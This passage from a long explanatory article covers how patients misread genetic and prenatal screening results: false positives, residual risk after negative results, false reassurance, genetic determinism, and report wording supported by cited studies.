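In January 2022 a New York Times investigation of these tests reported that positive results for rare disorders were wrong 85% of the time on average, a figure repeated in The Daily Beast's *Noninvasive Prenatal Testing for Rare Diseases Is Wrong More Times Than Right*. In April the American regulator, the FDA, issued a safety communication, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022). It put the positive predictive value at about 90% for Down syndrome but between 2% and 30%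 for microdeletions. The agency criticised laboratories for promising "peace of mind" and calling their tests "highly accurate", and said that women had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone.

Sun, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-free DNA screening for trisomies 21, 18, and 13*, followed 257 women at a hospital in Shaoxing, China, who had positive screens for the three common trisomies. Nineteen of them ended the pregnancy without a confirming test. Doctors established a diagnosis for 224 of the positives, and 90 of those were false. At that rate, seven or eight of the 19 fetuses would have been unaffected, although some of the women may have had other evidence, such as an abnormal ultrasound.

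The Association for Molecular Pathology (2022) supported better education about the tests but objected to what it took to be the FDA's claim that they are inaccurate. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "accurate". A test with 99.8% specificity is accurate in the sense that it rarely gives any one woman a false alarm, but most of its alarms can still be false.

The 9% in the invented case is close to a real result. Schwartz, Kohan and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical experience of laboratory follow-up with noninvasive prenatal testing using cell-free DNA*, checked 349 positive screens for microdeletions in five regions of the genome and confirmed 9.2% of them. Newer figures are often higher. *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines* reports a study of 18,289 pregnancies in which up to 53% of positives for a deletion at 22q11.2, the cause of DiGeorge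 syndrome, were correct. In *Application of non-invasive prenatal testing for fetal chromosomal disorders in low-risk pregnancies*, 70% of positives for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA were correct.

The highest figure comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of non-invasive prenatal screening for 15q11q13 copy number variations*. They screened 90,693 women for deletions and duplications in one region of chromosome 15. Nine of the eleven women who tested positive had a diagnostic test, which confirmed the result in eight. That is 89%, or 73% if both untested women had false positives. With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 89% figure runs from about 52% to nearly 100%.

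These studies don't contradict one another, because they differ in both specificity and base rate. Chen and colleagues' study had at most three false positives among more than 90,000 women, so the test's specificity was above 99.99%, higher than any in the table. The 22q11.2 deletion alone affects roughly 1 fetus in 1,000, but all missing and duplicated stretches of DNA together are more common, which raises the predictive value for the group. So no single predictive value holds for "microdeletion screening", and a report that uses one from another condition or laboratory could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

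### What helps, and how many people still fail

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments on natural frequencies. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), McDowell and Jacobs's finished meta-analysis found that people solved 4% of problems stated in percentages and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies, so 76% of answers were still wrong in the better format.

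To find out why some people still go wrong when given counts, Weber and colleagues asked students to write out their working. Many had converted the counts back into percentages and then got stuck on a formula they would not have needed if they had kept the counts. The researchers blame schooling, because German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may not regard counts as proper mathematics. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, who may need the help least.

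A tree diagram makes the counts easier to follow. It splits 1,000 women into 10 with cancer and 990 without, then splits each group by test result. Of the 10 with cancer, 8 test positive and 2 negative; of the 990 without, 95 test positive and 895 negative. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a tree raised the share of correct answers whether it contained percentages or counts. People who solved the problem took a median of about three minutes with a tree of counts and ten minutes with percentages in text.

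Training also helps. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, spent an hour teaching 577 medical students to turn percentages into frequency trees. The students tried one problem given in percentages and one given in counts, both before and after the lesson.

| Share of correct answers | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
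| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, tree only | 22% | 60% |
| Feufel and colleagues, before training | 36% | 68% |
| Feufel and colleagues, after training | 64% | 89% |

The figures from Feufel and colleagues probably overstate how much both remedies help. Every student got the puzzle about a choir in counts and the one about poisonous mushrooms in percentages, so the choir puzzle may have been easier for other reasons. Students also saw the same two puzzles again straight after the lesson, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

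A randomised trial was less favourable to trees. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, showed 231 South Korean medical students a 15-minute video that taught either frequency trees or the formula. The tree group answered 87% of the questions correctly immediately afterwards and the formula group 86%. A month later the scores were 72% and 68%, a difference that could easily be chance. Trees had a clear advantage at one month only among students who had never studied the subject (75% against 59%), and the researchers had not planned that comparison when they registered the trial. The test was multiple choice and the students scored 69% before the training, so they had limited room to improve. Still, the trial suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a short lesson, whichever method it teaches.

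### Why counts help

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. According to the ecological rationality account, the human mind is suited to counts because for most of our history people learned about risks by meeting cases one after another. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's comparison with a pocket calculator, which will fail with Roman numerals if it is built for Arabic ones, even though its arithmetic is sound. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people evolved reasoning mechanisms that take frequencies as input.

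Supporters of the nested sets account think people succeed when they can see that the 8 women are part of the 10, and that the 10 are part of the 1,000. On this account, any format that makes this visible should work, not only counts.

If the nested structure is what matters, counts that hide it should not help, and percentages that reveal it should. Johnson and Tubau report that counts without the nested structure work little better than percentages. This does little to undermine the ecological account, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had always defined natural frequencies as counts within a breakdown of one group. In the tree study, putting percentages in a tree raised correct answers from 6% to 22%, so structure helps even without counts. But counts in plain text reached 42%, so they must add some benefit that a tree of percentages lacks. People may have an evolved affinity for counting,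 or the calculation might just be shorter with counts.

If the mind handles frequencies automatically, they should help nearly everyone, but if people have to think their way through the subsets, careful and numerate thinkers should gain most. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested this in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* and found that differences in how people think predicted how well they reasoned. Together with Chapman and Liu's result, this counts against a purely automatic process. But Hoffrage and colleagues cite studies in which natural frequencies helped even children aged about ten, who can't have had much practice at formal analysis.

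The evidence seems to favour nested sets over ecological rationality as a psychological explanation, but both lead to mostly the same advice for writers, which is to start with one group and relate every number to it. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) does, however, associate them with different pictures: nested sets with overlapping circles, and ecological rationality with icon arrays, whose figures a reader can count. Fenwick and colleagues think the long argument over formats has distracted researchers from how people learn to reason this way. They point out that people can also learn to do it with percentages, and counts may simply be the easiest place for a beginner to start.

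### Two positive tests in a row

Natural frequencies become awkward when a second test follows the first. In the mammogram example, 8 women with cancer and 95 without it have tested positive once. To find how many would test positive again, the reader has to go back to percentages and take 80% of 8 and 9.6% of 95, which gives about 6 and 9. So about 40% of the women who test positive twice (6 of 15) have cancer.

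Likelihood ratios make this easier. The positive likelihood ratio is the multiplier from the carrier example, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and here it is about 8. The reader applies it to the odds once for each positive result:

10 to 990 → 80 to 990 → 640 to 990

Odds of 640 to 990 are a probability of 39%, which matches the count apart from rounding.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a crossover trial comparing the two methods. All 329 students, about half of them in medicine and the rest in psychology, used both methods in random order. After one positive test, 36.2% got the right answer with natural frequencies and 21.6% with likelihood ratios. After two, likelihood ratios did better, with 10.6% correct compared with 4.9% for natural frequencies. That difference is real, but about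 nine in ten students still got the answer wrong with likelihood ratios, so the method is not yet suitable for a patient leaflet. Even with natural frequencies, the most common mistake after one test was the inverse fallacy, giving the test's sensitivity as the answer.

The multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent, and they may not be when a prenatal blood test is repeated. The FDA notes that DNA in the mother's blood sometimes shows an abnormality that is present in the placenta but not in the fetus. A second blood sample would contain DNA from the same placenta and could well produce the same false alarm. A second positive would then add little evidence to the first.

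### Giving the reader the answer

Nearly all of these experiments ask people to calculate a predictive value, and most score any wrong figure as a failure. A patient doesn't need to calculate anything if the report contains the answer. For the invented microdeletion, the report could read: "Of 100,000 pregnancies like yours, about 220 have this result. In about 20 of them the fetus has the deletion, and in about 200 it does not. A diagnostic test can show which is true for you."

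The report should include this because the clinic may not supply it. Simon, Van Hook and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Survey of Obstetrical Providers' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Use*, questioned 22 American doctors, nurses and midwives about screening for the 22q11.2 deletion. All six trainee doctors said they never ordered it, although their standard panel included it unless someone opted out. Only ten respondents felt informed enough to counsel patients about it. The sample was tiny, and 71% of the people contacted didn't reply. Patients often know less. Riches, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Screening*, interviewed 17 pregnant women, most of whom had heard of the blood test. Few could describe it accurately, some hadn't realised it can't give a diagnosis, and three called it a "gender test".

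Schulz and colleagues object that a ready-made predictive value isn't enough, because the base rate has to fit the individual patient. A counsellor can account for this by multiplying the patient's odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the invented test, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.002, or 400. A woman whose chance was 1 in 4,000 before the test has odds of about 1 to 10, or 9%, after a positive result. If an ultrasound had already raised her chance to 1 in 100, her odds would be about 4 to 1, or 80%.

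The share of positive screens that were correct differed by about as much between groups of women in Shaoxing. It was 15 of 16 among women whose doctors had seen thickening at the back of the fetus's neck on ultrasound, and 11 of 36 among women who had simply asked for the test.

Positive results were also more likely to be correct when the laboratory signal was stronger. Sun and colleagues divided the positive results for Down syndrome by how far the amount of chromosome 21 DNA exceeded the normal range. Of the 82 stronger results, 98% were correct, compared with 10% of the 29 weaker ones. They chose the dividing line using the same data, so it would probably be less accurate at separating correct results from false alarms in new cases. Even so, the overall figure of 75% would have been much too low for most of the 111 women and far too high for the rest.

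## Explaining a negative or average result: how much risk remains

Negative results for rare conditions are nearly always correct because so few people have the condition. In the invented microdeletion case, about 99,780 women test negative and only five carry an affected fetus. But a woman can learn almost nothing from a correct negative result if the test would have missed the problem anyway. She needs to know her *residual risk*, the risk that remains after a negative or average result, and how it compares with the risk she started with. *False reassurance* means that she lowers her estimate of her risk more than the result justifies.

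### Four kinds of good news

Suppose that four women have close relatives with breast cancer, and each gets good news from a genetic test.

Anna takes a consumer test that checks for a few variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. It finds none of them, but she could carry one of the thousands of other harmful variants, so her risk is almost the same as before.

Beth's sister carries a harmful BRCA1 variant, so Beth had about an even chance of carrying it too. A laboratory tests Beth for that exact variant and doesn't find it. If the test detects the variant 99% of the time when it is present, her chance of carrying it drops from 50% to about 1%. This is the most reassuring result in this group, but it removes only the extra risk from the family's variant. Beth still has roughly the same risk of breast cancer as other women, which in the United States is about 12% over a lifetime.

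Carla has an equally thorough test, also negative, but nobody knows what caused the cancers in her family. Her relatives may have had a BRCA variant that she didn't inherit, in which case her risk is like Beth's. Or the cancers may have come from a variant in a gene the laboratory didn't examine, or from many common variants acting together, and Carla could have inherited those variants. Her doctor can't tell which, so her family history still counts. If a relative who has had cancer tested positive for a variant, Carla's negative result would become much more informative.

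Dana gets a low polygenic score for breast cancer. Such scores usually leave out rare, powerful variants like those in BRCA1, so she could still have a harmful BRCA1 variant. Her doctor can estimate her remaining risk by multiplying the average risk by the relative risk for her score. If the relative risk is 0.7, the 12% lifetime risk for women in general becomes about 8%. But if Dana's family history had already doubled her risk to 24%, and the score's effect is independent of family history, her risk is now about 17%, which is above average despite her low score.

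### A panel that finds one carrier in ten

Suppose 1,000 women like Anna each have a 10% chance of carrying a harmful variant. The consumer test finds 10% of carriers and never gives a false positive.

- 100 women carry a harmful variant.
- 10 of these 100 test positive and 90 test negative.
- All 900 women without a harmful variant test negative.

Of the 990 women who test negative, 90 (9.1%) are carriers, so Anna's chance of being a carrier has fallen from 10% to 9.1%.

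The company could truthfully tell her that 91% of such negative results are correct, but 90% would have been correct without any test.

How much a negative result is worth depends on the share of carriers that the test can find:

| Share of carriers found | Carriers missed per 1,000 women | Chance of being a carrier after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
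| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

Anna probably cares more about her risk of cancer than about whether she carries a variant. If carriers have a 70% lifetime chance of breast cancer and other women 12%, then with a 10% chance of being a carrier, her risk before the test was 17.8% (0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 12%). After the negative result it is 17.3%. Even a perfect test could have lowered it only to 12%, and in a family with several unexplained cancers the real figure might be higher.

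### The three-variant BRCA test

These numbers are close to those for a real product. In 2010 the oncologist Pamela Munster sent her saliva to 23andMe, which sells genetic tests directly to the public, and later opted in for its BRCA test. She was relieved when the result was negative. Two years later she learned that she had breast cancer, took a more complete test at another laboratory, and found that she carried a BRCA mutation. Munster, who helps to lead a BRCA research centre, tells her story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Don’t count on 23andMe to detect most breast cancer risks, study warns*.

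23andMe's test looked for three variants that are most common among Ashkenazi Jews. In 2019 Invitae, a diagnostic company and potential competitor, estimated how many carriers such a test would miss, using results from more than 100,000 people who had taken its own, much broader test for breast cancer risk. About 5,000 had a harmful variant, and the three-variant test would have missed nearly 90% of them.

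Most negative results can be correct even when a test misses 90% of carriers. If 5,000 of 100,000 people are carriers and the test misses 4,500 of them, about 99,500 people test negative and 4.5% of those are carriers. A negative result therefore lowers a person's chance of being a carrier only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. A press release from the American Society of Human Genetics (2019), about a later version of the analysis with 119,328 patients, states that most patients would have received false negatives, but that can be true only of the patients who had a harmful variant.

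The 90% is also an average across two groups, so one explanation of a negative result can't be accurate for both. The test would have missed 19% of Ashkenazi Jewish carriers and 94% of other carriers. If a woman starts with a 10% chance of being a carrier, a negative result lowers it to about 2% if she is Ashkenazi and about 9.5% if she is not.

Invitae had a commercial reason to publish these figures, but specialists outside the company found them credible, partly because smaller studies had similar findings. Doctors had referred the patients for testing, so carriers were probably more common among these patients than among 23andMe's customers. This difference has less effect on the share of carriers missed, which depends mainly on which variants people have.

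23andMe replied that its website makes clear that the test covers only three variants. The website did make this clear, but customers don't always realize that a negative result therefore leaves some risk. In Francke, Dijamco and colleagues' *Dealing with the unexpected*, a study by 23andMe's own researchers, one customer recalled giving their doctor a printout: "it confirmed like, oh, I'm not at risk and that was that."

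In 2023 the FDA cleared an expanded version of the company's test that reports 44 BRCA variants, still a small fraction of the harmful ones. Because companies change their lists, a doctor who sees a negative consumer result should check which variants that report covered.

The Society's release describes the same problem with a test for two variants in MUTYH, a gene linked to colorectal cancer. People with harmful variants in both copies of the gene have a nearly 100% lifetime risk of the cancer, according to the researchers, and the test would have missed 40% of them.

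Thorough tests can also be wrong. In 2017 a genetic counsellor doubted two negative results from the laboratory Invitae in a family with a history of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. Retesting showed that both patients carried the variant.

### What a negative prenatal screen rules out

*Patient Perception of Negative Noninvasive Prenatal Testing Results* (2016) reports a survey of 94 women in and around Houston, Texas, who had just had a negative prenatal blood screen. They had received more explanation than most patients get. Each had seen a genetic counsellor, usually for 45 to 60 minutes, and a counsellor had phoned with the result and repeated that some risk remained. Even so, 34% thought there was no longer any chance of Down syndrome.

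Strictly speaking, they were wrong to treat a negative result as zero risk, but not by much. The paper gives the test's sensitivity for Down syndrome as about 99.2%. For a woman of 40, a negative result lowers the chance from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6,000. For a woman of 20, it leaves a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and rounding that down to zero would change few decisions.

The women made a more serious mistake about conditions that the test doesn't look for. Only 13% correctly answered that their risk of other genetic conditions was no lower than before, while 49% thought it was much lower and 29% thought there was no longer any chance of a genetic problem. About 70% worried less about genetic disorders in general. But a screen for extra or missing whole chromosomes doesn't change the chance that part of a chromosome is abnormal. Some women also believed that the test checks the structure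 of the heart, perhaps because many had an ultrasound around the same time.

A counsellor who mostly explains that the test is "not 100%" for Down syndrome is therefore addressing the smaller error. She would do better to explain what the test doesn't cover.

Only 94 of the 225 women contacted took part, and nearly two-thirds of them had a degree. Women without a degree were more likely to say that no chance of trisomy 13 or 18 remained, so misunderstanding may well be more common among pregnant women generally.

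### What customers believed after an average result

The best evidence on average results comes from the Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) Study, which followed people who ordered consumer genetic tests in 2012. In one analysis, 617 customers of 23andMe rated their risk of up to eight diseases before they saw their results and again six months later, giving 4,075 pairs of ratings. The scale ran from 1 ("much lower than average") to 5 ("much higher than average").

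23andMe called a result "decreased" if the customer's genetic risk was less than 0.8 times the population's, "elevated" if it was more than 1.2 times, and "typical" if it was in between. After adjustment for people's initial ratings, their ratings fell by 0.49 points after a decreased result and rose by 0.37 after an elevated one. They also fell by 0.23 after a typical result.

That last change is odd. Customers had already rated their risk below average (a mean of 2.63, where 3 means average). Such a rating can be reasonable, since a non-smoker has a below-average risk of lung cancer even with typical genes, but a typical result is no evidence for an even lower one. Ratings fell slightly (by 0.13) even when the result matched what the customer had expected. The researchers suggest that people who had feared a bad result felt relieved and took the relief as good news. Customers may also have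 forgotten their earlier answers or grown more optimistic over the six months.

A separate analysis of the same project found less change. Carere, VanderWeele and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing on perceived risk*, looked at four cancers in 1,154 customers of 23andMe and Pathway Genomics. Six months after an average result, customers' ratings of their risk had fallen by 0.15 for breast cancer, 0.14 for prostate cancer and 0.04 for colorectal cancer, but had risen by 0.22 for lung cancer. Carere and colleagues suspect that some customers hadn't known that genes affect lung cancer, so merely receiving a genetic result for it made the disease seem more likely.

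Several differences between the analyses could explain the gap. One is the choice of diseases. The fall of 0.23 is an average over eight diseases, four of which Carere and colleagues didn't study, including Alzheimer's disease, for which better-than-expected results produced the largest fall (0.71 points). This explains lung cancer less well, because the 23andMe customers' ratings for it fell after results that matched their expectations, though these were not always average results. Wording may also have mattered, because Pathway told customers with an average result to "focus on disease prevention" and learn about their family history, advice that implies some risk remains. The statistical models also differed, because one compared each person's ratings across diseases and the other treated each cancer separately. Carere and colleagues also had to count decreased results as average, because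 Pathway's reports didn't separate them, but this should have made any fall larger, since decreased results lower people's ratings more.

A small average change can hide larger changes in individuals. Among women with an average result for breast cancer, about 30% had lowered their rating after six months, 19% had raised it and half hadn't changed it. Some of the 30% were probably correcting an exaggerated fear. The ratings can't show how many, because they aren't probabilities.

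Customers with average results didn't obviously start to neglect their health either. Thomas (2016), in *Studies probe value, impact of direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, reports that customers with elevated cancer risks mostly described no more change in diet, exercise or screening than customers with average or lower risks. The project had no untested group, so both groups could have become slightly more or less careless.

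### "Genetic invincibility"

Experiments give stronger evidence that good genetic news can do harm. In *An experiment assessing effects of personalized feedback about genetic susceptibility to obesity*, Ahn and Lebowitz (2018) gave people a saliva test disguised as genetic screening. At random, they told some people that they very probably carried genes that raise the risk of obesity, told others that they very probably didn't, and gave the rest no genetic feedback. People with the low-risk result thought healthy diet and exercise were less effective than people in the other two groups did. They were also more likely to choose unhealthy food from a menu. Ahn and Lebowitz call this a *genetic invincibility* effect.

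Participants were assigned their results at random, so the feedback must have caused the difference. It is less clear that they were making a mistake. In a later paper, *The symptom discounting effect*, Ahn and Perricone (2022) concede that someone with a low genetic risk of obesity might reasonably worry less about diet and exercise. They therefore chose to study alcohol, a case in which the reassurance would be plainly false.

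A person's genes may affect whether she starts to drink too much. But once she is drinking more than she means to, the damage to her liver or her job is the same whatever made her start. Ahn and Perricone compare this with wet grass, which is equally slippery whether rain or a sprinkler made it wet. Once the direct cause of an event is known, earlier causes don't change how likely the event is, a principle statisticians call the causal Markov condition.

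In the first of three experiments, people rinsed their mouths with a mouthwash that secretly contained glucose and put a test strip under their tongues. The strip changed colour, and the researchers told them this meant they had no genetic predisposition to alcoholism. Before and after the test, they imagined that they had begun to drink heavily. Each time, they answered ten questions on a 0 to 10 scale about how serious that would be and how urgently they should get help. In the other two experiments, people only imagined the test result.

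Ratings of seriousness fell each time. Among people without a drinking problem who received no explanation, they fell by about a quarter to half a point, with effect sizes (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) of 0.23 to 0.50. Problem drinkers also rated the symptoms as less serious after the result.

These changes are small, and not all of them are irrational. Two of the ten questions asked how confident people were that they or a relative could stop drinking without help, and genes might well affect that. The first experiment left out the third of participants who doubted the saliva test, although the later experiments got similar results without relying on belief in it. None of the experiments measured whether participants drank more.

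### Whether low-risk results change behaviour

Trials with real genetic results are less alarming, but few were designed to detect false reassurance. *Impact of Genetic Notification on Smoking Cessation* reviewed six studies in which some smokers learned whether they had a gene variant linked to a higher risk. The informed smokers were more likely to quit than the others in three studies and less likely in the other three, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

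Two of the studies tested smokers for a gene called GSTM1, and most participants got the lower-risk result. If good news made smokers complacent, these studies should show less quitting among smokers who were told their result. In one, they were 1.47 times as likely to quit as those not given a result, and in the other 0.92 times. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.90 to 2.39 and 0.37 to 2.27), so a moderate harmful effect would be hard to detect. The figures also combine smokers who got good news with those who got bad news.

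The same limitation applies to *Effects of polygenic risk score communication on health outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 27 randomised trials published up to March 2025. People who learned their score were 1.12 times as likely to attend screening as people who didn't (interval 0.77 to 1.61). Learning the score had no significant effect on perceived risk, diet or exercise. But if some people attend screening because their score is high and others skip it because theirs is low, the two effects could cancel out in a comparison like this.

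Szczuka, Krzywicka and colleagues reported less comforting results for low-risk people in *Are There Any Effective Behavior Change Strategies for Communicating Genetic Risk*, a review of 18 trials of genetic information for preventing or treating obesity, with nearly 8,000 participants. Genetic information without counselling was ineffective overall and sometimes counterproductive for people at low risk. They may choose worse food or neglect exercise, according to a summary from SWPS University, where several of the researchers work. The review compared the trials in words and did not calculate an average effect, so it does not show that low-risk people do worse on average.

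*Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, a review of how people react to their results, found only one study of false reassurance about depression. In that study, 57.5% of participants said they would consider themselves resilient to depression regardless of the stress they faced.

People seem reluctant to give up screening. Clayman, Cheam and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and primary care clinician perspectives on polygenic risk scores*, interviewed 42 American veterans aged 40 to 60 about screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test. Each man looked at three invented reports, placing him at the 10th, 60th and 90th percentiles of genetic risk. Most did not expect to delay or cut back on testing after a low score, and none said he would give it up. One man said a low score would reassure him but he would "still want regular testing".

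Some of these men, who seemed immune to false reassurance, had misread the low score as a high one. They took the 10th percentile for a 10% risk, or thought that any percentile above zero called for action. One said he would treat the 90th and 10th percentiles the same: "Anything over zero." A man who keeps going for tests for these reasons has not understood how much risk remains.

It isn't obvious that all of these men should have kept up their testing. PSA tests lead some men to treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them, and one hope for polygenic scores is that men at low risk could safely have fewer tests. On that view, too little reassurance is also a problem. Some of the 28 clinicians Clayman and colleagues interviewed would have tested low-risk men every two years instead of every year, but others ordered the test with all routine blood work and didn't expect to change.

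These answers were hypothetical, and men may act differently when a reminder arrives two years later. One participant said that after a low score he would "sort of kinda procrastinate with a little". Men who had never had a PSA test were somewhat more open to putting off their first one.

### Wording that was tested

The usual way to counter false reassurance is to tell people they can still get the disease. When 23andMe tells customers it has found no risk variants, it adds that other genes, lifestyle and environment also matter. Customers understood this kind of information well enough for the FDA to authorise several of the company's tests. But people can understand a caveat and still feel safer than they should, so Ahn and Perricone tested whether a caveat changed people's judgements.

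The researchers wrote an explanation of alcoholism modelled on 23andMe's. In the first two experiments, it prevented the drop in seriousness among people without a drinking problem but made no detectable difference to problem drinkers, who needed it most. For the third experiment, they wrote a longer version that added the wet grass example and explained that heavy drinking does the same harm whether or not genes caused it. They randomly assigned 1,341 people to read the short text, the longer one or neither.

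| Explanation given | No drinking problem: seriousness before and after | Problem drinkers: seriousness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.73 → 6.18 | 5.93 → 5.66 |
| Other causes exist | 6.82 → 6.58 | 6.25 → 6.10 |
| Other causes exist, and the harm is the same | 6.61 → 6.64 | 6.24 → 6.32 |

The short text roughly halved the drop in both groups, and the longer one removed it. Ahn and Perricone conclude that people need to hear both that other causes exist and why a negative result doesn't make existing symptoms less dangerous.

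The longer text may have seemed to work because some participants repeated what they had just read. It told them that alcoholism can damage health, work and relationships, and a few minutes later the questionnaire asked whether their drinking would do harm or interfere with their work and social life. The researchers also had to exclude 579 of the original 1,920 participants, who wrongly recalled being asked to imagine *having* the genetic risk. It is unknown whether the longer text would still work a month later, or after a real test.

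Still, the result suggests a way to write about other tests, which is to deal directly with the wrong conclusion that the reader is likely to draw. For Anna, that conclusion is that she has no harmful BRCA variant. Her report could read:

"This test looked for a few harmful BRCA variants and found none. It cannot detect most of the others. Of 1,000 women with your family history, about 100 carry a harmful variant. Of 1,000 women with your family history and this result, about 91 do. A full BRCA test can find most of the variants that this one misses. Until you have had one, the screening advice for women with your family history still applies to you."

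The two counts are there because a residual risk on its own can mislead. If Anna read only that her chance of being a carrier was 9%, she might assume the test had lowered it from something much higher.

A pregnant woman of 40 needs a different message: "Your chance of having a baby with Down syndrome was 1 in 50 and is now about 1 in 6,000. The test did not cover most other genetic conditions, so your baby's chance of having one of those has not changed."

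The sentence about screening has to be just as specific. "Talk to your doctor about screening" leaves Dana to guess whether her low polygenic score means she can skip her next mammogram. If her clinic wants her to keep the usual schedule, the report should give the date of her next appointment. If a clinic wants low-risk men to have fewer PSA tests, it should tell them how many years to wait and why that is safe, because the veterans' answers suggest most men won't cut back on their own. Ahn and Perricone tested neither residual-risk figures nor screening instructions, so a clinic that uses either should ask its own patients what they believe and plan to do next.

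## Genetic risk read as destiny: the evidence and the remedies

People can remember the number in a high-risk result correctly and still misread it. A woman who learns that she has a 39% chance of a disease may assume that nothing she does will change it. This is *genetic determinism*, the belief that genes fix an outcome and that behaviour and environment hardly matter.

In trials where people received real genetic test results, they mostly went on living as before. Some psychologists have feared that the tests would spread determinism and lead people to give up on diet, exercise or therapy, and laboratory experiments give that fear some support. Others have hoped that bad genetic news would frighten people into healthier lives.

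### Why a genetic cause sounds final

The psychologists Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine offered an explanation in *Genetic Essentialism* (2011). People tend to assume that things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are, so that a tiger brought up by sheep is still a tiger. Dar-Nimrod and Heine argue that many people now think of genes as this inner nature, and so treat anything genetic as fixed. Such people take the gene for the real cause and stop looking for others, and they see everyone who carries it as alike and different from everyone else. They also think of the outcome as natural, which can make interfering with it seem pointless or even wrong.

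Genetic determinism is roughly right for a few diseases. Someone who inherits the full mutation for Huntington's disease, which destroys nerve cells in the brain, will almost certainly develop it if she lives long enough, regardless of diet or exercise. *Salutogenomics* links determinism to the habit of treating such single-gene diseases as the model for all others.

Most genetic risks are nothing like this. A common variant of the gene FTO, for example, raises the risk of obesity. *A Randomized Trial Examining the Impact of Communicating Genetic and Lifestyle Risks* (Wang, Gordon and colleagues, 2016) reports that each copy is associated with about 1.2 kg of extra weight, and that exercise can reduce the effect. About 16% of adults have two copies. The researchers told participants with two copies that their risk of obesity was 1.3 times that of people with none. They also gave some participants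 a relative risk based on how much television they watched, which was 1.4 for 6 to 20 hours a week and 1.9 for more than 40. So a fairly ordinary amount of television came with a higher relative risk than two copies of the variant, although television watching may partly reflect other habits.

The word "heritable" adds to the confusion. Heritability describes how much of the variation among people in a population is associated with their genetic differences. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that obesity is 81% to 92% heritable, which sounds as if a person's weight were at least four-fifths settled at birth, but these figures don't show how much her weight would change if she lived differently. If everyone in a town started eating twice as much, they would all gain weight, and heritability could stay the same.

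Reading that genes cause obesity may affect how much people eat. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 162 Canadian students read a newspaper article and had cookies to eat. Students whose article attributed obesity to genes ate 52 g on average, compared with 33 g for those whose article attributed it to psychological and social causes and 37 g for those whose article didn't mention weight. The amounts varied so much (the standard deviation in the first group was 42 g) that a few hungry students could account for part of the gap. The students had also learned nothing about their own genes.

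### False results and physical performance

*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018), by Bradley Turnwald and colleagues at Stanford, separates the effect of having a gene variant from the effect of believing that one has it. The researchers tested people's genes, then told them at random, regardless of the results, that they had either a high-risk variant or a protective one.

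In the first experiment, 116 people heard about a gene linked to exercise capacity. Those told they had the unfavourable variant showed less endurance in a running test than those told they were protected. Their heart and lung measurements and their ratings of how hard the exercise felt differed in the same direction. In the second, 107 people heard about a gene linked to feeling full and then had a nutrition shake. Those who believed they had the "hungry" variant felt less full afterwards, and a hormone in their blood also differed. On some measures, people's beliefs about their genes had a larger effect than the genes themselves.

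That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single common variant usually has so small an effect that a study of this size would struggle to detect it. The experiments also measured performance on a task that followed the news, so they can't show whether anyone was still running less a month later or gained weight.

The statistician Thomas Lumley writes in StatsChat's *Placebo genes?* (2019) that an effect like this is possible, since sugar pills can have one, but he also suspects that chance inflated the results. In a simple comparison of two groups of 58, a difference must be at least about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant (1.96 × √(2/58)). If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result would exaggerate it by at least 80%. Journals and newspapers prefer significant results, so those are the ones readers hear about.

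The bodily measurements also don't independently confirm the result. If, by chance, more people in the "high-risk" group were having a bad day, both their lung measurements and their running times would be worse.

Lumley also points out that the hormone results don't fit very well with the idea that a belief about the hunger gene imitates the gene's effect. Earlier research had linked the gene to ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite, but Turnwald and colleagues found no difference in ghrelin. They found one in GLP-1, which the body releases after eating. A belief could still affect hunger through a different hormone from the gene, but it wouldn't be imitating the gene. Lumley would have liked to know whether bad news about hunger also made people worse at exercise. If it did, people may have been responding to being told they had "bad genes" in general.

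### Telling people that they are prone to depression

Believing that genes determine depression could be particularly harmful, because people who expect to stay depressed may not seek treatment or keep it up. In *Blue Genes?* (2018), Woo-kyoung Ahn and Matthew Lebowitz gave people with depressive symptoms a sham saliva test like the one in their obesity experiment. *Know Too Much?*, an article in the student magazine *Yale Scientific*, reports that 786 people believed it was a real genetic test.

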